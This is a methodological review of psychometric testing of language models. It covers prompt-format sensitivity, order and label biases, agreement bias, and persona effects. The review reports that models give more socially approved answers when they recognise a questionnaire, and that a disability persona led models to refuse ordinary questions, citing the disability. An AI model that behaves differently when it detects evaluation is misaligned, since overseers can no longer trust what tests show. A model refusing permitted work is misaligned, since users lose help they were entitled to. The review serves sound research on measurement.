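The early evidence came from small changes to the prompt's format. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, collected 693 questions from 39 psychological questionnaires and gave them to 17 models. They rewrote every item as a statement followed by a yes-or-no question asking whether the model agreed, and read only the first token of the answer. They then changed the prompt in ways no human respondent would care about, such as ending it with a question mark instead of a colon, adding a space, or writing "Response" instead of "Answer".

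Adding a single space after the colon took Falcon-7B from valid answers on every question to none. Replacing the colon with a question mark cut Llama 2 13B's valid answers from 100 percent to 3 percent. On average across the models compared, 60 percent of answers stayed the same after the switch to a question mark, and 84 percent stayed the same when "Response" replaced "Answer".

The strongest models in the study did much better. GPT-4 kept 88 percent of its answers when the question mark replaced the colon and between 91 and 95 percent under the other changes. FLAN-T5 XL, a much smaller model that Google trained to follow instructions, kept at least 96 percent throughout. All of these models are now old, and several had little or no training in following instructions, so the worst figures are mainly of historical interest. But before interpreting a score, a tester should still check how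 often the model gives a valid answer under each prompt.

Jung and colleagues tested 17 newer models, from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They presented each item separately, ran each model five times at its default temperature, and counted how many answers stayed the same when they rephrased an item. Reliability was acceptable when they made small changes to the wording or changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt, but it dropped when they reversed the answer options.

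Their standard for "acceptable" consistency is lenient, because a model can meet it and still be less consistent than nearly every person in the sample. They flagged a model only if its consistency was an outlier relative to their human participants. They used the usual rule for outliers, which sets the lower limit at one and a half times the interquartile range below the first quartile. If the middle half of the participants had kept between 60 and 80 percent of their answers, for example, a model would have had to keep fewer than 30 percent to be flagged.

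The models ran at temperatures that allow random variation, so some of their answers would have changed between two runs of the same wording. People also change some answers when they are asked the same question twice, so the comparison with people is reasonable in that respect. But the share of changed answers is too high as an estimate of the effect of rewording alone.

Tosato and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with more than two million responses. They used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, for a total of 71 items. The paper gives the number of models as 25 in one place and 29 in another, but 23 of them took part in the comparisons of rewording and conversation history. These ranged in size from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers told the models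 to reply with a single digit and nothing else, and set the temperature to zero except in the tests of reasoning.

In the basic experiment, they shuffled the order of the questions 250 times. The models answered the questions one after another in the same conversation, so each prompt included the earlier questions and answers. At temperature zero, question order can affect an answer only through what the model has already read, so shuffling would have made no difference if each question had started a new conversation.

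Larger models gave more stable answers to the same question, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. This is a modest amount of variation for a single answer, and much of it could cancel out across a whole scale. Still, it contradicts the expectation that a model at temperature zero has one fixed answer.

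Some of the gain in stability may also come from the limited range of the rating scale. Larger models rated themselves higher on desirable traits such as conscientiousness and lower on undesirable ones such as psychopathy, often beyond the usual human range. Answers close to the end of a scale have little room to vary. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Because of it, a falling standard deviation is weak evidence of a more stable personality.

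To measure the effect of rewording, they compared the variation across paraphrased questions with the variation across shuffled ones. For the 19 models under 50 billion parameters, they found no significant difference. Rewording produced about as much variation as shuffling, which had already produced a good deal, so this result doesn't show that small models are insensitive to wording. For the four larger models, paraphrasing produced significantly more variation than shuffling.

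Four models are weak evidence for a claim about size. The paper also compares conversation histories on the same four models, and reports a p-value below 0.001 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With only four pairs of values, that test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the calculation must have used smaller units, presumably the individual questions. The result could therefore be reliable for these four models and still be poor evidence about other large models. Across all 23 models, the correlation between size and the effect of paraphrasing was 0.39 (p = 0.067).

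Compared with asking each question on its own, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation greatly increased the variation in the smaller models and reduced it in the four larger ones. Perhaps the larger models use their earlier answers as a guide to later ones, while the longer text disrupts the smaller models' answers. If so, the larger models' stability comes partly from the conversation and could disappear when the same questions are asked separately. A tester who wants to estimate the effect of wording alone should start a new conversation for each item.

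Reasoning before answering made the answers less stable. In the GPT-OSS models, variation rose with reasoning effort, and in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models it was higher with reasoning than without. Most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models nevertheless became more confident in their answers. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the models produce different justifications on different runs and then give answers that match them.

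That explanation is plausible, but these tests ran at temperature 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning makes many more random choices before its answer than one that writes a single digit. Repeated runs with the questions in a fixed order would show how much of the variation comes from these random choices. Either way, the finding supports Messing's rule about keeping the level of reasoning constant, since a set that mixed prompts with and without reasoning would combine two different amounts of scatter.

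Tosato and colleagues also gave the models personas. A teacher and a Buddhist monk scored lower on the undesirable traits than the default assistant, and the monk's answers varied less. Personas based on the diagnostic criteria for antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia scored higher on those traits and lower on the desirable ones, and the schizophrenia persona's answers varied more. The researchers suggest that inconsistency could be a sign of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One persona is very little evidence for this, and disorganized speech is among the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia, so erratic answers may be part of playing that role.

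They conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior. The experiments varied model size, prompts, personas and reasoning, but did not isolate the effect of architecture, and they measured only self-description. The experiments do show that an answer from one ordering and one wording can be a poor guide to the answers under others, and that neither a larger model nor a temperature of zero removes the problem.

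### How much of the scatter comes from scoring and vague prompts

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua et al., 2025) argues that rigid scoring inflates the apparent sensitivity of models to prompts. Suppose the right answer is B, Paris, and the scoring rule accepts only a letter. A model that writes "Paris" gets no credit. If one prompt tends to produce letters and another words, measured accuracy will differ between them even though the model's knowledge is the same. The risk is greatest when a model writes freely before it chooses an option.

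Rigid scoring accounts for many of the worst results in Shu and colleagues' study. Llama 2 13B kept only 2 percent of its answers when the prompt ended in a question mark, but it had given valid answers to only 3 percent of the questions. Both figures are low mainly because the scoring rule couldn't use the model's answers.

The objection does not undermine other results in the same study. The smallest BLOOMZ model gave a valid answer to every question under both endings, but only 46 percent of its answers were the same, about what random guessing would produce. Llama 2 7B-Chat gave valid answers to 94 percent of the questions with the question mark and kept only 33 percent of its original answers. Agreement that far below half is hard to explain as scatter, and suggests that the new ending shifted answers in one direction, from mostly yes to mostly no or the reverse.

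Invalid answers can't explain the results of Tosato and colleagues either. Such answers made up 0.00 percent of responses in their paraphrasing experiment and at most 0.35 percent in any experiment. Ratings of 3 and 4 are also different answers under any sensible scoring rule, unlike "B" and "Paris", which are the same answer in different forms.

But questionnaires have their own scoring problem. At temperature zero, the model returns the most probable digit. If one wording gives 4 a probability of 0.51 and 3 a probability of 0.49, and a paraphrase reverses the two, the recorded answer drops by a full point while the probability-weighted average drops by only 0.02. A large shift can also leave the recorded answer unchanged, for example when the probability of 4 falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied more on questions where the models were less certain, with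 a correlation of 0.465, so near-ties may well account for some of their scatter. Scoring the same runs by both the most probable digit and the weighted average would show how much.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They trace part of the sensitivity to underspecified prompts, which leave the model to guess the task or the form of the answer. Results vary more under such prompts. On this view, some apparent sensitivity to wording is a reasonable response to vague instructions, much as people would answer a badly explained questionnaire in more varied ways.

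Vague instructions and rigid scoring can also combine. If a multiple-choice prompt doesn't ask for a letter, a model may answer in another format, and a rule that accepts only letters will then reject the answer. But vague instructions are a poor explanation for what Tosato and colleagues' prompt produced, because it defined all five points of the scale and asked twice for a single digit.

The items may have been more ambiguous. "Is talkative" doesn't specify whom a chatbot should compare itself with, or in what kind of conversation. If that was the cause, replacing the items about human experience should have reduced the variation, but the adapted questionnaires produced about as much as the originals, and the models were less certain of their answers. However, the adapted version still contains "Is talkative" word for word, so removing references to human life didn't necessarily make the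 questions more specific. Nobody has yet compared items that specify the situation with items that don't, using the same models and the same number of paraphrases.

A tester should write one fully specified prompt, confirm that nearly all answers under it are valid, and then paraphrase it. Adding a missing instruction changes the task, so the tester has to add it before paraphrasing and include it in every variant. The exception is when the tester wants to measure how a chatbot scores across its users' own prompts. Users often write vague requests, and a tester who cleans them up will underestimate the scatter that users encounter.

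It is hard to say whether paraphrases still cause this problem in newer models. The best evidence comes from a grading task in the April 2026 version of the paper, in which Messing had three groups of models judge the same 24 items from a safety benchmark under three paraphrases of the judging prompt. The interaction between item and prompt accounted for 5.5 percent of the variance in the older group (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), 0.5 percent in a newer group (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), and 0.6 percent in a group of three recent open-weight models, which anyone can download.

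The figure for the three commercial models is hard to compare with the older group's. The commercial models disagreed with each other so much about particular items that this disagreement made up 60.6 percent of the variance, which shrinks every other share. The open-weight group is a better comparison because its variance is otherwise divided much like the older group's, and its drop looks real. This result is encouraging but still tentative, because it comes from only 24 items and three paraphrases.

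The newest models in the questionnaire studies date from 2025, and Tosato and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only the reasoning test, with shuffled questions and no paraphrases. No published study appears to have measured how much the scores of frontier models released in 2026 vary across paraphrases of a psychometric questionnaire.

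## Checking order, format and test cues for one-directional shifts

Averaging over paraphrases won't remove a bias that affects all of them, such as a tendency to choose the last answer option. To find such a bias, a tester needs to change the suspected cause in another version of the test and check which direction the results shift.

### Signed and absolute differences

Suppose a tester gives the same questionnaire to four models under prompt A and prompt B, and their scores change by +0.4, −0.4, +0.2 and −0.2 points. The mean signed difference is zero, so prompt B doesn't raise or lower scores overall. The mean absolute difference, which ignores the signs, is 0.3. If all four scores had risen by 0.3, both measures would be 0.3. Only the signed measure, therefore, distinguishes an overall shift from changes that cancel out.

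The absolute measure also includes ordinary variation between runs. If scores from repeated runs of one prompt are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, two runs will differ by about 0.23 on average. A tester should work out this baseline before calling a model sensitive to prompt changes.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, used both measures. They gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English, five times under each of two prompts. Prompt A opens with "You are now completing the", followed by the questionnaire's name, and prompt B opens with "Please complete the following". The request for a rating also differs slightly, and the remaining instructions are the same. For each pair of matching scores, the signed difference is

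$$\Delta = \frac{S_B - S_A}{U - L}$$

where S_A and S_B are the scores under the two prompts, and U and L are the top and bottom of the scale. A rise from 3.5 to 3.7 on a five-point scale gives 0.2/4, or 0.05. Dividing by the range makes it possible to compare questionnaires with different scales.

Shao and colleagues tested the signed differences against zero for each of 20 traits. Their main comparison instead averages the absolute differences for each model and questionnaire, which shows how much the scores moved but not in which direction. By this measure, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, and a questionnaire on moral foundations was the most sensitive of the seven.

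A signed difference in this study would also be hard to attribute to wording, because the researchers ran prompt A in April 2026 and prompt B in June, and they acknowledge that the models may have changed in between. Alternating the two prompts within the same few days would have avoided this problem.

Each signed test also pools up to 90 pairs of scores from only nine models. If prompt B raised a trait score in some models and lowered it in others, the pooled average could be near zero even though every model's score had shifted. A tester should calculate the signed difference for each model before averaging across models.

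### Position and label

In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) gave GPT-4 three lists, such as three sets of five countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. They filled the lists at random, so an unbiased model would choose each position and each label about half the time. They presented each of 180 sets of lists in 32 ways, covering every combination of list order, label order, label type (letters or symbols), question wording ("closer" or "farther"), and whether the model had to explain its answer.

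GPT-4 chose the option shown first in 63 percent of cases and B over C in 74 percent. The two biases can add up. When the lists appeared in the order A, B, C and the question asked which was closer, GPT-4 chose B 92 percent of the time. Most people would write this version without thinking about it.

Brucks and Toubia suggest that models favor common tokens, and B is more common than C. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the label bias to 54 percent, but the share of answers going to the first option rose from 54 to 73 percent. GPT-4 seems to have relied more on position when the labels offered fewer cues. Asking for an explanation reduced both biases without removing either.

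In a further experiment, a sentence warning that the order and labels were random didn't help. It left GPT-4's biases almost unchanged and produced a preference for the second option in Llama 3.1 instead.

Taking the majority answer across all 32 versions did work. GPT-4 then split its choices almost evenly between the two lists (50.01 percent for one of them), as did Llama 3.1 (50.06 percent). The least biased individual prompts differed between the two models, so a tester couldn't have used one neutral prompt for both.

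A smaller design, in which the tester swaps the two options but leaves the labels in place, is often enough. Each option then appears once as "first, labeled B" and once as "second, labeled C", so averaging the two results cancels the combined advantage of position and label. The tester needs to move the labels separately only to find out how much of the advantage comes from position and how much from the letter.

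The GPT-4 version in these experiments dates from June 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The direction of the shift may also not carry over to other tasks. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on World Values Survey questions, with ten kinds of change to the wording and answer options. Across more than 167,000 simulated interviews, every model favored the last option, though to varying degrees, and larger models were generally more robust.

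Presenting a rating scale in both directions also shows how large the position bias is. Suppose a model would score 3.5 without the bias, and its bias toward the last option shifts the score by 0.3 points. It scores 3.8 when the options run from 1 to 5 and 3.2 when they run from 5 to 1. The average, 3.5, is the unbiased score, and half the difference, 0.3, is the bias. This assumes the bias is equally strong in both directions, which may not hold for a model that already scores close to one end of the scale. Each number also has to keep its meaning. If 5 means "strongly agree" in one version and "strongly disagree" in the other, the comparison mixes a preference for a position with a preference for a number.

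Such biases can change a study's conclusion. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, in which GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives and saving humans over animals. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of these preferences.

Balancing the order of the options can remove position bias but may leave no useful signal. A model that always picks the first of two options will choose each answer half the time once the tester balances the order, just as a model with no preference would. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports a similar result for 43 models given questions from a United States census survey. The models favored certain positions and labels, such as the letter A, and when the researchers randomized the order, the answers moved toward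 uniformly random. A tester should therefore report how often the model gives the same answer in both orders, along with the balanced score.

### Agreement and other leanings toward one end of the scale

Reversing the order of the options doesn't remove a tendency to agree, because a model that favors "agree" can still choose it at the other end of the list. Reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers the trait score, can check for this tendency. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A model that agrees with both is either contradicting itself or responding to something other than the content.

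Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this into a calculation. They write the answer to an item as

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b pushes every answer toward the same end of the scale, and ε is noise. If F and R are the average raw answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, then

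$$\hat{\theta} = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat{b} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model's raw answers on a 1-to-5 scale average 4.2 for the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.4 for the reverse-keyed ones. Reverse-scoring turns the 3.4 into 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, so the model could look anxious on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items (4.2) or calm on one with only reverse-keyed items (2.6). Averaging these two scores gives an estimated trait of 3.4. The raw answers average 3.8, which is a bias of +0.8 from the midpoint of 3.

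The bias cancels out of an ordinary score only if the scale has as many forward-keyed items as reverse-keyed ones. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so a tenth of the bias, or 0.08 points in this example, stays in the ordinary score.

They gave this 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models, one item at a time, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the forward-keyed items tended to agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive for every trait, from +0.61 to +0.81. Models that gave higher ratings to "I worry about things" also tended to give higher ratings to "I keep my cool." By the equation, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance between models and 9 to 16 percent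 of the variance between people.

Like a reliability coefficient, the 81 to 90 percent figures depend on how much the respondents differ in the trait, and these models may differ very little. The figures don't measure how much of any one model's score is bias. Still, an unbalanced questionnaire would rank these 56 models mostly by their bias, which is a serious problem for comparing them.

Meyer and colleagues found that some models' answers leaned toward the high end of the scale and others' toward the low end, so "agreement bias" is too narrow a name for the effect. These leanings would partly cancel in a signed average over the whole panel. But each model's leaning was stable within the same kind of questionnaire, so it is a systematic error in a claim about that model.

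The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 models and a Claude Opus model, but it didn't disappear. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, their bias was about as large as the median person's. Among the 46 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the bias declined only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant.

The bias also inflated Cronbach's alpha. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which would satisfy most testers. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. The pattern also appeared in behavioral tasks, including choices between lotteries, where labeling the risky option A instead of B is equivalent to reverse-keying an item.

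Many published questionnaires have too few reverse-keyed items, and writing new ones changes the questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items instead, but nobody has tested whether this works for language models. Reversing the scale could separate the trait from a preference for a position or number. It would probably not help with a preference for the word "agree", because the word moves with the scale.

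### Recognized tests and approved answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. A language model may have learned from its training text how people present themselves on questionnaires, or its developers may have trained it to present itself well. Either could affect its answers more when the prompt looks like a test. Twenty items about moods and habits are much easier to recognize as a test than a single item is.

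Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, used this to design a check. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of between 1 and 20 items and started a new session for each batch. As the batches grew from 1 item to 20, GPT-4's average scores changed as follows:

| Trait | 1 item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change |
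|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.77 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.96 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.73 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 |

Every score moved toward the answer that people tend to prefer, by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. This average counts changes in the direction of the suspected bias as positive, including the drop in neuroticism. Averaging the changes with the signs shown in the table would give 0.48 points.

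With batches of 10 instead of 20, the shift was 0.98 human standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference, as expected if the shift is caused by the kind of test rather than any particular sentence.

Giving a model several items at once makes the survey easier to recognize, but it also lengthens the prompt and lets the model match its later answers to its earlier ones. Salecha and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that recognition matters. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. And when a prompt with a single item told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its answers shifted about as much as they did with five items at a time. The second result is more convincing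 because that prompt added the cue without adding other items.

They also tried a version of the questionnaire with only reverse-keyed items. If larger batches only made GPT-4 agree more, scores such as conscientiousness should have fallen on this version. Instead, they shifted in the same direction as before, by roughly half as much. Agreement therefore can't explain the whole shift. It may explain part of it, but the reversed items also contained negations, which language models handle unreliably, and that could also have weakened the effect.

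O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, applied the same check to questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. Four models answered as "a random member of the public", 100 times with each item in a separate call and 100 times with the whole questionnaire in one prompt. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the whole questionnaire produced significantly more approved answers. These are the average scores for two of the models:

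| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini, single items | GPT-4o mini, whole | o1, single items | o1, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 15.8 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 17.5 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Alcohol use (AUDIT) | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| Healthy lifestyle (FANTASTIC) | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.6 | 70.8 |

GPT-4o mini scored much lower on depression but higher on drinking when it was shown the whole questionnaire. A tester therefore can't measure the shift on one questionnaire and subtract it from the scores on another, even for the same model.

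These results are a good reason not to assume that single-item scores are the accurate ones. Answering one item at a time, the models gave a random member of the public an anxiety score between 13 and 16 out of 21, compared with an average of about 3 in a large German survey. Presenting the whole questionnaire at once lowered the scores to between 7.6 and 10.1, which is closer to real people. O'Malley treats the human averages only as a rough guide, since the prompt didn't specify an age, sex or country. He also offers other explanations for the shift, including that a long prompt encourages a more clinical style and that a mixture of items pulls answers toward the middle of the scale. The comparison is good evidence that presentation changes the score, but much weaker evidence about which score is right.

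### What balancing can and cannot remove

Averaging two versions of a test cancels a bias if it raises the score in one version and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Suppose a model would score 3.5 without any bias, the order of the options adds or subtracts 0.3, and recognizing the test adds 0.8. The two orders give 4.6 and 4.0. Their average, 4.3, is free of the order bias but still 0.8 too high. Comparing the two scores doesn't reveal this error, because both versions contain the same cue.

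Shao and colleagues' two prompts have this limitation. Both name the questionnaire, so test recognition could shift scores substantially even if the signed difference between the prompts were zero. Detecting that shift requires a version without the name, and preferably also one that presents items one at a time.

Reverse-keyed items don't solve the problem either. A model that favors answers that make it look calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", just as it would if it were really low in neuroticism. As Meyer and colleagues point out, their calculation therefore counts social desirability as part of the trait. A model's estimated bias can be zero even when much of its score comes from giving socially approved answers.

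A model can recognize a test without having memorized it, so checking for memorization isn't enough. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) describes several checks, including hiding the key word in an item and asking the model to supply it, or asking the model to answer so as to reach a given score. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that 37 models recalled very little of a Lithuanian questionnaire's published wording. The highest recall rate was 4.7 percent, and recall was unrelated to how the models ranked in the study. Memorized wording is therefore an unlikely explanation for those rankings, but the models could still have recognized what kind of test it was.

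Another approach is to hide what the items measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), researchers gave models an item and the definition of a construct, and asked whether the item measured it. The models did much better with established questionnaires than with items that describe a scenario and a possible response. On the scenario items, they performed near chance, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. A model that can't tell what an item measures will find it harder to choose the approved answer on purpose. But models may also miss the connection because it is weak, so testers who use such items need separate evidence that the items measure the construct.

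## Measuring how a persona moves the average score

Testers who add a persona to a prompt usually expect the answers to change. Measuring how much of the change comes from the persona takes care, because the added text also makes the prompt longer, is only one possible wording of the role, and may interfere with other instructions.

### Setting up the experiment

Suppose the tester wants to know how far the archivist persona lowers a chatbot's extraversion score. A workable design has five steps:

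1. Choose the items and write several paraphrases of the instruction, here four. Every condition uses all of them.
2. Run the test with no persona.
3. Run it with a neutral sentence in the persona's place, such as "The bus to the station leaves every twenty minutes."
4. Run it with several wordings of the persona, here three.
5. For each instruction, subtract the neutral score from the persona score, and average the differences.

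The results might look like this:

| Instruction | No persona | Neutral sentence | Archivist (average of three wordings) | Archivist minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 | −1.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 | −1.1 |

The score falls by 1.2 points in total, but the neutral sentence alone lowers it by 0.1, so the persona's effect is −1.1 points.

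Without the no-persona condition, the tester can compare personas only with each other. If a party host scores 4.7 and the archivist scores 2.3, the 2.4-point gap could come from the host, the archivist or both. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and names three studies that lacked this baseline.

Without the neutral sentence, the tester can't separate the role's effect from that of a longer prompt. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave 12 personas to six models, including two trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 model. In those two, every persona raised the average scores on reasoning, coding and science questions, even when it was unrelated to the subject. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the longer prompt. But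 they compared personas with other personas, and a passage of the same length with no role in it would test this more directly.

Neutral text is hard to find. "You are a helpful assistant" assigns a role, and even the sentence about the bus could have some effect, so it's better to use several neutral texts. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control, along with a condition that had no persona. They tested seven models on five datasets. In every case, the answers varied more across 162 personas than across the 30 paraphrases, so rewording alone doesn't explain the differences between personas.

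Testing a persona with only one wording is an example of the single-prompt trap, because the measured effect can depend on the wording. Suppose the baseline average is 3.4 and the three archivist wordings average 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6. A tester who used only the first wording would report an effect of −1.4, while one who used only the last would report −0.8.

The instructions also have to match across conditions. In the table, scores differ by 0.6 points between the first instruction and the fourth, whether or not the model has a persona. If the tester ran the no-persona test with the first instruction and the archivist test with the fourth, the score would seem to drop by only 0.6 points. If the instructions were swapped, it would seem to drop by 1.8.

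### Early studies of ability

Ability tests are a simpler place to start than personality questionnaires, because each question has a correct answer. A persona may affect how well the model uses its knowledge, though it can't add to that knowledge.

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5 on questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU. Each prompt used one of six wordings to ask which answer the model would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. On average, the models scored highest when impersonating an expert in the question's subject, lower as an expert in another subject from the same field, and lower still as an expert from an unrelated field.

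The study had no condition without a persona, so it can't show whether an expert persona makes the model more accurate than it is with no role at all. It did include four neutral personas, such as "student" and "average person". With GPT-3.5, these scored about as well as experts from the same field, so the gap between those experts and the ones from unrelated fields seems to come from the unrelated roles lowering accuracy. Only experts in the exact subject did better than the neutral personas.

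In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) compared prompts that included a role with prompts that contained only the question. They tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, with templates that assigned the role either to the model ("You are a lawyer") or to the person it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The current version of the paper covers nine open models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly raised it. Matching the role to the subject of the question raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point compared with a mismatched role.

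Zheng and colleagues also looked for the best role for each question. Accuracy rose considerably when they used the right answers to choose the role, but their methods for choosing in advance did little better than picking a role at random. Some of the apparent gain must be luck, because a model that is unsure about a multiple-choice question will probably answer it correctly under at least one of 162 roles.

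Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects in *Bias Runs Deep*. They assigned 19 identities, based on race, gender, religion, disability and political affiliation, and tested them on 24 datasets in subjects including mathematics, science, law and programming. Their main results are for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They used three wordings of the persona instruction and ran each three times, because the answers varied slightly even under greedy decoding.

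On average, accuracy was at least 35 percent lower for "a physically-disabled person" and "a Religious person" than for "a Human". This is a relative drop, such as a fall from 60 percent to 39 percent. Accuracy did not drop significantly for the personas of a man, a woman or a Caucasian person, and it did not differ significantly between "a Human" and no persona.

The "Human" persona serves as a control for the wording of the instructions. One of the three instructions told the model that its responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the other two asked it to stay true to the identity or role. Such wording could lead a model to change how well it performs. But the model didn't lose accuracy when it got the same instructions with the "Human" persona, so the wording alone can't explain the drop. The model must have combined the instruction with a stereotype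 about the identity.

Lower accuracy sometimes reflected refusals to answer, which are not evidence that the model reasoned badly. For the physically disabled persona, 58 percent of the errors were refusals, and the model often gave the disability as its reason. The rest were wrong answers, and average accuracy alone doesn't separate the two.

Of the four models Gupta and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo had the least bias, with 42 percent of personas affected. They counted a persona as affected if its accuracy dropped significantly on at least one dataset. This criterion is lenient with two dozen datasets, because each comparison could show a significant drop by chance. The average drops of 35 percent in GPT-3.5 are much harder to attribute to chance.

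It isn't clear why Gupta and colleagues found much larger effects than Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues mostly used occupations and family or social roles, with a bare "You are a" template. Gupta and colleagues used social identities, told the model to stay in character, and tested different models. Testing both sets of roles with both kinds of instruction on the same model would show which of these differences mattered.

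### Expert personas on newer models

More recent studies have mostly tested whether adding an expert persona to a prompt helps. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks with verifiable answers. They measured a persona's advantage as the model's accuracy with the persona minus its accuracy without one. Depending on the model and type of expert, the advantage was positive or not significant on 78 to 100 percent of tasks. However, when Gemma 2 27B played a highly specialized expert, it did worse on 22 percent of tasks and better on 11 percent.

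Some of these experts had fixed descriptions, such as "an expert in biology". For others, a language model read each question and described a suitable expert, such as an expert in the properties of the ceiling function (which rounds a number up). Across all models and tasks, only the tailored experts brought a significant gain, especially the more specialized ones. But a tailored persona also reveals the question's topic. Testing a neutral sentence such as "This question is about the ceiling function" would show whether the gain came from the role or from the hint.

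The same study included personas that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green." These had a significant effect, usually harmful, on 14 to 59 percent of tasks depending on the model, with drops of up to almost 30 percentage points. The researchers scored each model by its worst result across 12 names or six colors. This exaggerates the problem, because the worst of 12 results will usually fall below the baseline even if names have no effect. But in a regression using all the results, names and colors still lowered accuracy on average, so choosing the worst result can't explain the whole effect.

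If a short irrelevant sentence lowers accuracy, an expert persona may match the no-persona baseline because the expert role makes up for a loss caused by the extra text. The same score would then be a gain over neutral text. Both comparisons are legitimate, but someone deciding whether to add a persona to a product needs the comparison with no extra text.

Hu and colleagues found a clearer drop on MMLU, where accuracy was 71.6 percent without a persona, 68.0 percent with the shortest expert description and 66.3 percent with the longest. They suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the added length of the prompt could also lower accuracy.

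On other tasks, longer personas worked better. The shortest version of a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests refused on one benchmark by 8.9 percentage points, and the longest raised it by 17.7. Expert personas also raised the grades a language model gave to written answers in five of eight categories, including information extraction and science, but lowered them for coding, mathematics and the humanities.

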